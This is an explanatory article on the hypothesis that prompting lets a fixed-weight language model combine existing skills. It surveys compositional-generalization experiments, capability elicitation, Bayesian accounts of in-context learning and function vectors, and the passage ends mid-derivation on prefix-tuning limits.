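# Capability explosion under prompting: how a prompt could make a language model combine skills it already has

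## The claim and the terms it uses

Capability explosion under prompting is the hypothesis that a language model can perform far more kinds of tasks than anyone has tested, because a suitable prompt can make it combine skills it already has. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Suppose a model can translate a word into French, spell a word backwards and name a country's capital. If it can also chain these skills on request, testing the three separately shows only a small part of what it can do.

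The phrase "explosion of capabilities" comes from Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), who trained small models on artificial tasks for *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They concluded that "an appropriate prompt could make the model compose its capabilities", which would arguably make it hard to work out what a trained model can do. Their wording is tentative, and their experiment gives a reason for caution, because models trained only on single skills did not combine them.

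### How a prompt reaches a model

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Spelling, capitals and spaces affect how text is split, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens.

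Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Developers run huge amounts of text through a network of simple computing units, which predicts each next token. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called the model's weights, to improve the predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). It produces a base model, which developers usually train further on instructions or rewards before the public uses it.

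A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The model uses the same weights to answer a question about French grammar and to write a sonnet, and neither prompt changes them. So if a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the model has not changed.

A prompt is the input that a model continues. It can be a single question or many pages of instructions and documents. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so everything the model writes becomes part of its input. Direct prompting asks for only the final answer, while step-by-step prompting (or chain of thought) has the model write intermediate results, which it can then use. Many products add a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, keeps notes, runs tools such as a calculator,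 and divides the work into parts.

In-context examples are worked cases inside the prompt. A user might write "cat, tac; sun, nus; lamp," and a good model will continue with "pmal", even though the prompt never mentions spelling backwards. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, use the term in-context learning for cases where a model learns a task, or gets better at one, from information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They mention Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, when the prompt included teaching material on the language. Whether such a prompt brings out a skill or creates one is a separate dispute.

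### The argument in five steps

A skill, in what follows, is one operation that a model performs reliably by itself. Composition means using the output of one skill as the input of another, or satisfying several skills in a single output, as in a correct proof that is also a sonnet. The argument then runs:

1. The model has separate skills.
2. It can combine them.
3. A prompt can call up a given combination.
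4. The number of combinations multiplies as the number of skills grows.
5. So nobody can list everything the model can do, and tests will undercount it.

Most of the evidence that models have skills comes from ordinary tests such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark might check whether a model can tell that a passage is toxic, and Ramesh and colleagues observe that benchmarks often concentrate on narrow abilities like this one. Good scores do not show whether the skills are separate inside the network. To find that out, researchers have to look at its internal computations.

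It is harder to show that a model has combined skills, because it may have memorized the answer to the combined task from its training text. The evidence has to be compositional generalization, which means success at combining known skills in ways that did not appear in training. Researchers can guarantee that a combination is new when they train a small model on data they wrote themselves, but outsiders can rarely do so for a large commercial model because they do not know what it was trained on.

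One theory in educational testing assumes that a person who has every skill a question requires can also combine them. Jo and Wilson (2025) describe it in *Position*, along with several other theories of what a test measures. Their example is the question 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. In the strict version of the theory, a person who has mastered both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. Anyone who lacks either skill answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. The formula has no term for the ability to combine addition and subtraction. That omission is probably harmless for schoolchildren, but whether a neural network can combine the skills it has is in dispute, and the assumption would have been wrong for the single-skill models of Ramesh and colleagues.

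To show that a prompt can call up a chosen combination of skills, an experimenter has to hold the weights fixed and vary only the prompt. The founding experiment, by Ramesh and colleagues, is weaker evidence for this than its conclusion suggests, because nobody had to find the right words. To remove ambiguity, they gave every function its own label and put the labels at the start of the input. They write that with real language models it can be difficult to guarantee that a prompt will guide the model to the desired capabilities, "let alone compose them".

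With *k* skills and chains of *n* steps, repeats allowed, there are *k*ⁿ chains. Twenty skills in chains of five give 3.2 million, and forty skills give about 102 million. These figures overstate the number of distinct tasks, since spelling a word backwards twice returns the original word, and many chains make no sense, such as spelling a word backwards and then naming the capital city of the result. Ramesh and colleagues avoided senseless chains by choosing functions whose outputs always serve as inputs for the others. Natural skills fit together less neatly, and only experiments can show how many of the sensible chains a given model gets right.

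The conclusion about tests needs separate evidence from cases where scores on single skills, or scores under ordinary prompts, underestimated what the same model could do. Anwar and colleagues cite Ramesh and colleagues for a mild form of the worry, that evaluators "may undercount LLM capabilities" in domains that have no benchmark. They add that evaluators may also overcount, because a model may use the same underlying capability to do well on two tests that look different. Ramesh and colleagues also say that if a model does not learn to compose skills, testing each skill on its own is enough.

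A system can have a great many abilities and still be easy to describe. A pocket calculator can do more sums than anyone could list, yet one sentence covers what it does. If a model could always combine its skills, a list of them plus the words "in any order" would describe it almost as well. A model is harder to describe when combining skills works in some cases and fails in others, or when nobody has the list. Ramesh and colleagues note that even the individual skills are hard to list because the pretraining data is generally unknown.

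### Two ideas with similar names

A capability explosion under prompting differs from an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good introduced the latter term in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for a process in which an "ultraintelligent machine" designs still better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Both works describe a sequence of improving systems, each of which helps build the next. A capability explosion under prompting involves one model with fixed weights, and the large number is a count of the skill combinations already available when training ended.

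A capability explosion would also differ from the appearance of new abilities as models get larger. Bengio and colleagues call a capability emergent when it appears unexpectedly during training and would be hard to foresee even for someone who knew every detail of how the model was trained. Anwar and colleagues write that overall performance improves predictably with more parameters, computing power and data, but specific abilities often do not. Research on emergence compares a model with a larger one or with an earlier stage of itself, while the capability explosion hypothesis is about a single model given two different prompts.

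### What it takes to have a capability

A capability is reliable performance on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The definition requires reliability because a program that prints random digits will occasionally print a correct sum. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 has the capability when allowed 100 attempts but not when allowed only one.

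People often leave out the conditions under which a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, takes the strict view that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers drew those capabilities out. Elicitation means drawing out a model's capabilities, whether by prompts, examples, tools, repeated sampling or light training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score under the best elicitation known. Someone may later find a better method, so the gap for a given test result can grow but never shrink. A latent capability is one that the fixed weights support but that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

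Jo and Wilson show why inferring ability from a score takes more care for a language model than for a person. Classical test theory treats a person's score as true ability plus random error, which averages out over many questions. For a language model, they add terms for systematic shifts caused by the phrasing of the question, settings such as the randomness of sampling, and the surrounding context. Asking more questions in the same style does not remove these shifts. To recover the underlying ability, they have to assume that the effects of phrasing cancel out across all natural phrasings of a question, but a typical benchmark contains only one phrasing of each.

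Their remedy suits someone who wants to know how well a model will perform for ordinary users. The capability explosion concerns the best prompt rather than the average one. If a model fails with ninety-nine phrasings of a task and succeeds reliably with the hundredth, its average score is low, but it has the capability when given that phrasing.

### Three conceptions of capability

Researchers do not agree on what a capability is. Anwar and colleagues set out three conceptions, and asking whether an invented model can add shows how much they differ. The model adds three-digit numbers correctly only when the prompt asks it to write out the carries. Asked directly for 478 + 256, it tends to get the answer wrong. Asked to go column by column, it writes that 8 + 6 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1; that 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so write 3 and carry 1; and that 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, giving 734.

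The domain conception defines a capability as a match between the model's behaviour and some target function over a stated set of inputs. Anwar and colleagues write this as *f*|_A ≈ *g*, meaning that the model *f* behaves like the function *g* (here, addition) on the inputs in *A*. The same model therefore counts as able to add when *A* contains sums with a request to write out the carries, but not when *A* contains the bare sums. These two statements are compatible, and people disagree only when someone reports one of them without specifying *A*. Anwar and colleagues mention such a disagreement in research on whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs, where studies reached different conclusions depending on the samples they used.

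On the internal computations conception, a model can add if some part of its network, a circuit, carries out addition, even when that circuit is inactive. Suppose a model gets 478 + 256 wrong when asked directly. An investigator might find a circuit that adds two digits and a carry, and the model would then count as having column addition despite its wrong answer. It might still have no circuit for the whole sum, since the written text holds the digits and carries between columns. Or the investigator might find a complete adding circuit that the direct question fails to activate, and the model would count as having been able to add all along. Behaviour alone does not show which of these is true. The conception therefore appeals to anyone worried about abilities that testing has missed, but Anwar and colleagues caution that technical problems may limit its use in practice.

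The latent factors conception comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Researchers give many tasks to many models and look for a few underlying variables that account for the differences in scores. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did this with 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified with reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. A more recent thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), uses 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. For the model that needs to write out its carries, this approach gives a position relative to other models rather than a yes or no. That position would be low if the tests used direct questions that the other models could answer, and higher if the tests asked for written carries. If writing out the carries helped every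 model equally, the analysis would not detect the improvement, because the differences between models would stay the same. The researchers also choose the labels for the factors, and Anwar and colleagues warn that a factor may not correspond to anything one would naturally call a capability.

The definition of capability as reliable performance under stated conditions is the domain conception, with the prompt counted as part of the domain. Ramesh and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a model has a capability when it accurately computes a given function, and they check this on random inputs. Whether capabilities "explode" depends on how they are defined. If each new combination that a model performs counts as a capability, twenty skills can yield millions. A count of circuits might find only the twenty and the machinery that chains them together, and Burnell and Hao needed three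 factors to account for most of the differences across 27 tasks. The number of tasks a model performs could therefore explode even if the model contains a fairly small stock of computations.

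## The experiment on small transformers that gave rise to the claim

ChatGPT correctly answered some made-up arithmetic questions that combined sums, squares and cubes, but got others wrong. Because the right answers might have come from memory, Ramesh and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on artificial data.

The experiment's models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the feed-forward part then processes the information at each token separately. The main model has 12 layers and about two million weights, which is tiny for a language model.

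### The task

Every input starts with task tokens, which are labels for the functions to apply, given in order. Most of the experiments use five task tokens. Six data tokens follow, each drawn at random from ten symbols, which can be thought of as the digits 0 to 9.

Most of the functions are bijections. Here, a bijection is a table that replaces each digit with a digit and never gives two digits the same replacement. The model has to apply it to all six digits. A few experiments also use permutations, which reorder the digits without changing them.

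Suppose F adds 1 to a digit, with 9 becoming 0, and G swaps 0 and 5. Applied to 4, F gives 5, which G then turns into 0. In the opposite order, G leaves 4 unchanged and F turns it into 5. On the six digits 4 9 0 5 2 7, F followed by G gives 0 5 1 6 3 8, while G followed by F gives 5 0 6 1 3 8. A model that has learned both tables but ignores the order of the labels will often be wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues wrote the training data in two formats. In the step-by-step format, the text shows the six digits that result from each function. In the direct format, only the final six digits follow the input. They trained each model on 100,000 sequences in one of the formats and varied which combinations of functions those sequences contained. They then tested each combination on 1,000 inputs and measured the share of output digits that were correct. Guessing would score about 10%.

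### Counting the combinations

In the main setup, each of the five positions has four functions of its own. Each position also allows the identity function, which changes nothing, so a five-label instruction can express a shorter chain. With five options in each of five positions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 instructions. Ramesh and colleagues call these in-order compositions, because every function stays in its own position. If any of the 21 functions (twenty plus the identity) can go in any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 instructions, and nearly all of them are out of order. The phrase "explosion of capabilities" refers to this growth.

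These figures count instructions, and different instructions can produce the same function. Only 10! = 3,628,800 bijections of ten symbols exist, so the 4,084,101 instructions must include duplicates. Many duplicates differ only in where the identity steps fall. For example, applying F and then doing nothing four times is the same as doing nothing four times and then applying F. Deleting the identities leaves 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 + 3,200,000 = 3,368,421 distinct chains. If those chains behave like random draws from all possible bijections, they produce roughly 2.2 million different functions.

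Ramesh and colleagues point out the same effect in another of their setups, where all five positions share the same four functions. That setup also has 3,125 instructions, but only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 are distinct. The main setup avoids this problem for in-order compositions because each function has only one position. Moving the identities therefore always changes which functions apply, and all 3,125 instructions should give different results unless two chains happen to coincide.

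### What the models learned

With written steps, models trained on between 30 and 100 of the 3,125 in-order compositions (at most 3.2%) got nearly all 3,125 right.

Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on 21 instructions in which at most one position held a function and the rest held the identity. The instructions covered all twenty functions, but the model did not generalize to the full set of compositions. When the researchers added ten in-order compositions to the training set, the model could do nearly all 3,125 compositions.

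The single-function model learned to chain a few functions before it learned to chain many, and it did poorly on chains of four or five. Those long chains make up 2,304 of the 3,125 compositions, so they largely determine the average. In a further test, models trained on chains of one fixed length mastered most in-order compositions only when those chains contained at least three functions.

Practice on single functions may have generalized so badly partly because the digits in a single-function sequence change at most once and then stay the same. A model that learned to copy the digits after the first change would fit this data perfectly but fail on every real chain. The trained models partly succeeded on short chains, so they did not follow this rule strictly, but nothing in their training data contradicted it.

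The models' success also depended on where functions appeared in the chain. Ramesh and colleagues tied functions to positions to imitate the way a skill in ordinary text tends to appear only in certain settings. Web text, for instance, mostly shows multiplication with short numbers. Models whose training data included 100 out-of-order compositions only partly learned to do others. Accuracy fell as more functions moved out of their usual positions and as the chains grew longer, and no training set in the experiment produced full success. The experimenters tested samples of the four million instructions, up to 1,000 for each combination of chain length and number of misplaced functions. Four million is therefore the size of the set on which the models partly succeeded, and they could reliably carry out fewer instructions than that.

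Direct answers were much harder, and a model trained to give them failed to generalize even after seeing 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions. Shortening the chain to two bijections did not help. A model trained on 500 of the 625 possible pairs could not do the other 125. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the model having to fit every step into a single pass through its layers.

Direct training did work when one function was a bijection and the other a permutation. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model could do them all. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is because the bijection acts on the digits' values and the permutation on their positions. It may matter as much that replacing digits and then rearranging them gives the same result as doing so in the opposite order, so the model never has to get the order right. With two bijections, as in the example of F and G, the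 order usually affects the result.

The type of network also mattered. LSTMs are an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes on 50 compositions with written steps. Some got more than 99% of the digits right on those 50, but none got more than 29% right on new compositions.

### Inside the trained models

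To find out where the computation happens, Ramesh and colleagues took the network's internal state after each part of each layer and converted it into a prediction, as if the network had ended there. In models trained with written steps, the predictions improved sharply after feed-forward parts in the later layers but rarely after attention parts. They also trained a model with a single layer, which could still do new in-order compositions. At each step, its attention focused on the label of the function due next and the digit that function should change. These findings suggest that attention picks the function and the feed-forward part applies it.

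They also proved that a one-layer transformer can work this way. Their construction uses the feed-forward part as a lookup table with an entry for every pair of function and digit. With 21 functions and ten digits, the table takes 210 internal units, and the trained models needed about 500. The agreement makes the account plausible for this task. However, both methods only observe the network. A stronger test would change the attention and check whether the model then applied a different function.

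### The prompt was a code

The experiment is good evidence that a network with fixed weights can follow thousands of instructions it has never seen, but it is not evidence that an unusual prompt can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. The prompts were lists of labels, with no other wording to try, so every success came from an ordinary prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues trained separate models for direct and step-by-step prompting, whereas asking a chatbot to show its working changes only the prompt given to one model. Their result therefore shows that training on written steps helps, but not whether asking for steps would help a model trained on direct answers.

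In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that contained only solved examples, from which the model had to work out the task. The model read strings of 15 bits (zeros and ones), and a hidden list specified some of the positions. The right answer was 1 if an odd number of those positions held a one, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden list defines a separate task, and with seven hidden positions there are 6,435 tasks.

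When the examples included running results (the answer for the first hidden position, then for the first two, and so on), models trained on about 122 tasks reached more than 95% accuracy on the other tasks. In a smaller version of the problem without running results, models scored only slightly above chance, no matter how many tasks they trained on.

If each task has *T* steps with *D* options at each, there are *D*ᵀ possible tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, an ideal learner needs to see only about *D* ln(100*DT*) of them, chosen at random. For 15 positions and seven steps, the formula gives 139, close to the 122 that worked in practice. The number of training tasks needed grew similarly when a model translated a word through a chain of languages, such as "butterfly" to "papillon" to "Schmetterling". A few hundred training tasks were enough for about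 a million chains.

### Which combinations the training has to contain

A random sample of combinations is likely to include every skill at every step. Abedsoltan and colleagues also tried two more restricted training sets, using ten bits and three hidden positions. First they removed from training every task that had both position 4 and position 6 on its list, and the trained model still got 96.2% right on those tasks. Then they removed only the tasks in which position 5 came second on the list. Accuracy on those was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The model could combine two items that had never occurred together in training, but it could not use an item at a step where it had never used it before.

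The out-of-order failures that Ramesh and colleagues found follow the same pattern, which a closer follow-up study confirmed. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chains of six bijections and chains of six text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. With the steps written out, the models were nearly perfect on new chains of the same length as those in training. Their accuracy fell steadily as the functions' positions in the test differed more from those in training.

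Writing out intermediate steps can fail almost completely when the training data contains very few combinations of functions. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used two functions. One moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moved every letter one position to the left within the string. They trained a model on three of the four possible pairings, leaving out the position shift applied twice. On that pairing, the model always wrote the correct intermediate step but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases.

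In the three training pairings, whenever the position shift came first, the letter shift came second, so the model never had to read the second label in those cases. Further training quickly repaired the failure, even when the missing pairing made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see the result as a sign that step-by-step reasoning copies patterns from training. This describes their model fairly, but training on three pairings of two functions put little pressure on it to learn anything more general. The models that succeeded in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments were trained on at least 30 compositions of twenty functions.

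Counting instructions is misleading because some are duplicates. A test instruction may be a new string of labels but compute a function that the model has already practised under another name. Pruthi and colleagues looked at how these duplicates affected direct answers. When the functions were random bijections without the identity, there were practically no duplicates, and direct models got exactly 0% of new chains right, even chains of two. Adding the identity created duplicates, and accuracy became nearly perfect. With text operations, accuracy was 4% when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did.

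Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy improved substantially if the training set included programs that did the same job but were written differently, and only a little otherwise.

Pruthi and colleagues use these findings to reinterpret the original direct results, where accuracy was low but not zero. They suggest it was probably above zero because the score averaged over compositions the model had trained on and because the identity introduced duplicates. The averaging is a convincing explanation, since a model that had memorized 2,000 of 3,125 compositions would already score at least 64%. The duplicates are a weaker explanation, because that test used in-order compositions with different functions in each position, so moving the identities creates no duplicates.

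They also conclude that direct models cannot generalize to compositions that are new functions. The pairs of one bijection and one permutation are a counterexample. All 625 pairs are different functions, and a direct model learned the whole set from 250 of them. This case is unusually easy, though, because the order of the two functions makes no difference.

A larger network does not remove the need for data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained models on a fixed two-step calculation. The first step turned two symbols into an intermediate value, and the second combined that value with a third symbol to produce the answer. The training data showed only the three symbols and the final answer. If two pairs of symbols give matching answers with each of several third symbols, a model can infer that the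 pairs share an intermediate value. The models reliably solved new examples only when the training data contained enough such evidence. The amount of data they needed grew with the number of symbols, at the same rate for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

### Single skills in larger models

The ten added compositions made a large difference to Ramesh and colleagues' small model, which raises the question of whether larger models also need practice in combining. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had learned to apply chains of three text functions. Its accuracy on new chains of four was 4.8%. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised this to 14.8% when the model trained on single functions and to 42.6% when it trained on chains.

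*CompoWorld* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a 35-billion-weight model trained as an agent to carry out tasks in software. One version learned from 1,000 recorded task runs that each took place in a single simulated environment, and the other from 1,000 runs that each took place in several environments joined together. On AutomationBench, a test of agent tasks, the first scored 12.83 and the second 33.33. On two other tests, training on single environments made the model slightly worse. The joined environments also produced more complex tasks, so practice in combining skills may account for only part of the gain.

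Both larger models had already been pretrained, and ordinary text is full of combined skills, such as a recipe that converts units while giving instructions. A large language model is therefore probably closer to the small model trained on some compositions than to the one trained only on single functions. This doesn't establish which skills its training text combined, or in which order.

### Learning to compose algorithms

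If a model reuses its skills, knowing the parts of a task should make the whole task easier to learn. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested this with transformers of 150 million weights. They based the models on LLaMA, another Meta design, and trained them from scratch.

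In one of the tasks, the model has to follow a chain through a list of words. For the list "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", the answer begins with the second word, xy. The model has to find the word to its left (ab), find the other word that begins with those letters (ab4fq) and write down the word to the right of that one (wv7ql). It then repeats these steps from the word it has just written until the chain ends. The model learned to look left, match and look right in separate training tasks.

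The model learned these smaller tasks from a total of 200,000 examples. After a further 100,000 examples of the full task, it got 0% of the full task right. It reached 93% with 500,000 examples and 97% with a million. A model trained only on the full task reached 98% with 750,000, so practice on the parts saved little or no data. The other three tasks in the study, which included multiplying long numbers, gave similar results. But a model that had mastered the full task needed less data to learn a simpler version of it than a model starting from scratch.

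This result looks like the opposite of what Ramesh and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Ramesh and colleagues' labels named every function in order, so the model only had to follow the list. In the word chase, one label stood for the whole procedure, and the model had to learn from examples that this meant looking left, matching and looking right. It also had to carry out all three operations before writing each word, which makes the task closer to the direct format.

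Thomm and colleagues' variations on the experiment suggest that the missing intermediate results were a large part of the problem. When they added training signals that made layers partway through the network predict those results, a model with 28 million weights learned the task from 300,000 examples. The larger model had scored 0% with that many examples.

In the same study, Thomm and colleagues tested two commercial models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, on the word chase, varying only the prompt. Both scored 0% with eight solved examples, and still scored 0% when the prompt added a description of the task, a request to work step by step, or examples with every step written out. GPT-4's best score was 19%, when it could write and run its own code. On a related task, reversing the chain and counting matches, GPT-4 scored 6% with examples alone and 42% with a prompt that included handwritten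 steps. They regard that improvement as GPT-4 carrying out someone else's algorithm, since the steps were already put together in the prompt.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, could not work out the word chase from examples alone. It reached 70% when the prompt included a description of the procedure and a request to go step by step. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so this result is closer to the claim about prompts than anything in the original experiment. However, the successful prompt specified which operations to combine.

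## How a prompt selects a computation in a fixed network

A prompt can determine what a language model does with a question, even though the model's weights are fixed, because the prompt and the question are both inputs to the same calculation. Similarly, a machine that multiplies two numbers doubles the second number when the first is 2 and triples it when the first is 3, though the machine itself doesn't change.

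### Prompting as inference over tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that a prompt is evidence about which task the text belongs to. Documents usually keep to one pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to infer the pattern from the first few sentences, and it uses the same ability on worked examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was".

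In this account, the model averages its predictions over all the tasks it might be facing, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks. Xie and colleagues write it as an integral, which also covers tasks that vary continuously.

Suppose a model can continue "[name] was" by doing one of two tasks, giving a nationality or giving an occupation, and its training makes the occupation task four times as likely. For Marie Curie, it answers "Polish" with probability 0.9 if the task is nationality and 0.05 if the task is occupation. Without examples, the probability of "Polish" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Suppose the prompt then includes the example "Albert Einstein was German", which is ten times as likely under the nationality task as under the occupation task. By Bayes' rule, the odds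 of nationality rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 0.71, and the probability of "Polish" rises to 0.66. A second, equally strong example raises these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.87.

More examples raise the probability of "Polish" toward 0.9 but never above it, because they affect only which task the model chooses, not how well it performs that task. If a task's starting probability is zero, no prompt can raise it.

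Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples in the prompt, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Their proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each. It also assumes that the model fits this text exactly, that the prompt's task is one of those that generated the text, and that the examples distinguish this task well enough from the others. They then trained small transformers and LSTMs on such artificial text. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden tasks in the training text were crucial to this.

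The theory's assumption that the task already exists matters most for combining skills. If a model has learned to reverse words and to capitalize them as separate tasks, the theory does not imply that a prompt can select "reverse, then capitalize". The model must also have learned that combination, or some general rule for combining, as a task. The small models of Ramesh and colleagues are consistent with this, since training on single functions was not enough, but adding ten compositions was. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Bayesian view, that for some target tasks no prompt is optimal and only changing the weights can overcome this limit.

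Language models may not follow Bayes' rule closely. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarizes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more example. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as a rough description of the examples' effect than as an account of the computation.

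### Vectors that stand for tasks

If a prompt selects a task, something inside the network should represent which task was selected. At each layer, a transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can carry much of the effect of a prompt's examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the vector at the last arrow, partway through the network. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the recorded one. The recorded vector came from a question about plums, so it could not simply contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector,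 the models reached only 10–20% accuracy.

The inserted vector could override the examples. In one test, the examples paired verbs with their past tense, while the vector came from a prompt that paired verbs with their "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such a vector. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work side by side and copy different information between tokens. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and extracted a function vector as follows:

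1. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
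4. They picked the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks and added up those heads' averages for the task in question.

They then added this function vector to the model's internal state, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model read a word with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces.

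The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests the vector triggers a later computation and does not contain the answer. Both groups' evidence is stronger than the probing of small transformers by Ramesh and colleagues, because they changed the network's internal state and observed the result.

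*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction of function vectors from worked examples to other prompts that specify a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the relevant attention heads without shuffled prompts, using a single run of the model per prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applies function vectors to newer models but fails to get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform a task from a vector alone. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says that how a network builds and uses these vectors "remains poorly understood", and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

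In theory, according to *Learning without training* (2025), examples in a prompt act like a rank-1 update to the feed-forward weights. Such an update multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to the table of weights. The stored weights don't change, and the effect lasts only as long as the prompt.

### Adding vectors to combine tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether arithmetic on function vectors could produce a combined task. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first item (Italy), another makes it copy the last (France), and a third makes it give the capital of the first (Rome). They calculated

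last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

and used the result as a vector for giving the capital of the last item (Paris). They built seven other vectors in the same way and compared GPT-J's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained ten examples of the combined task.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 95% |
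| Country to capital | 32% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 76% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 29% |
| Present to past | 89% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 7% |

The arithmetic was more accurate than the examples on three of the eight tasks. On capitals it nearly doubled the accuracy, so the weights supported better performance than the prompt with examples produced. It did worse on the other five tasks and almost completely failed on French.

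All eight tasks combine choosing an item with transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on these two operations using separate mechanisms. Chaining two transformations is harder with vector arithmetic. The sum of two vectors is the same in either order, but the right answer often depends on which transformation comes first, as it did for the digit functions F and G. Adding vectors therefore cannot explain how a model follows an ordered list of instructions.

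### What a prefix cannot change

A prefix is whatever comes before the user's input. It can be ordinary words or a soft prompt, which replaces the words with vectors chosen by an optimization algorithm. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer. It can do everything that a text prompt in the same position can do, so its limits apply to text prompts too.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved one such limit. In each attention head, a token divides its attention among the tokens it can read, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose that "it" gives 60% of its attention to "cup" and 40% to "table". If a prefix attracts half of the attention, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, but "cup" still gets one and a half times as much as "table". No prefix can change that ratio within the layer. If *a* is the share of attention that goes to a prefix of one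 vector, the head's output becomes

new output = *a* × (fixed vector from the prefix) + (1 − *a*) × (old output)

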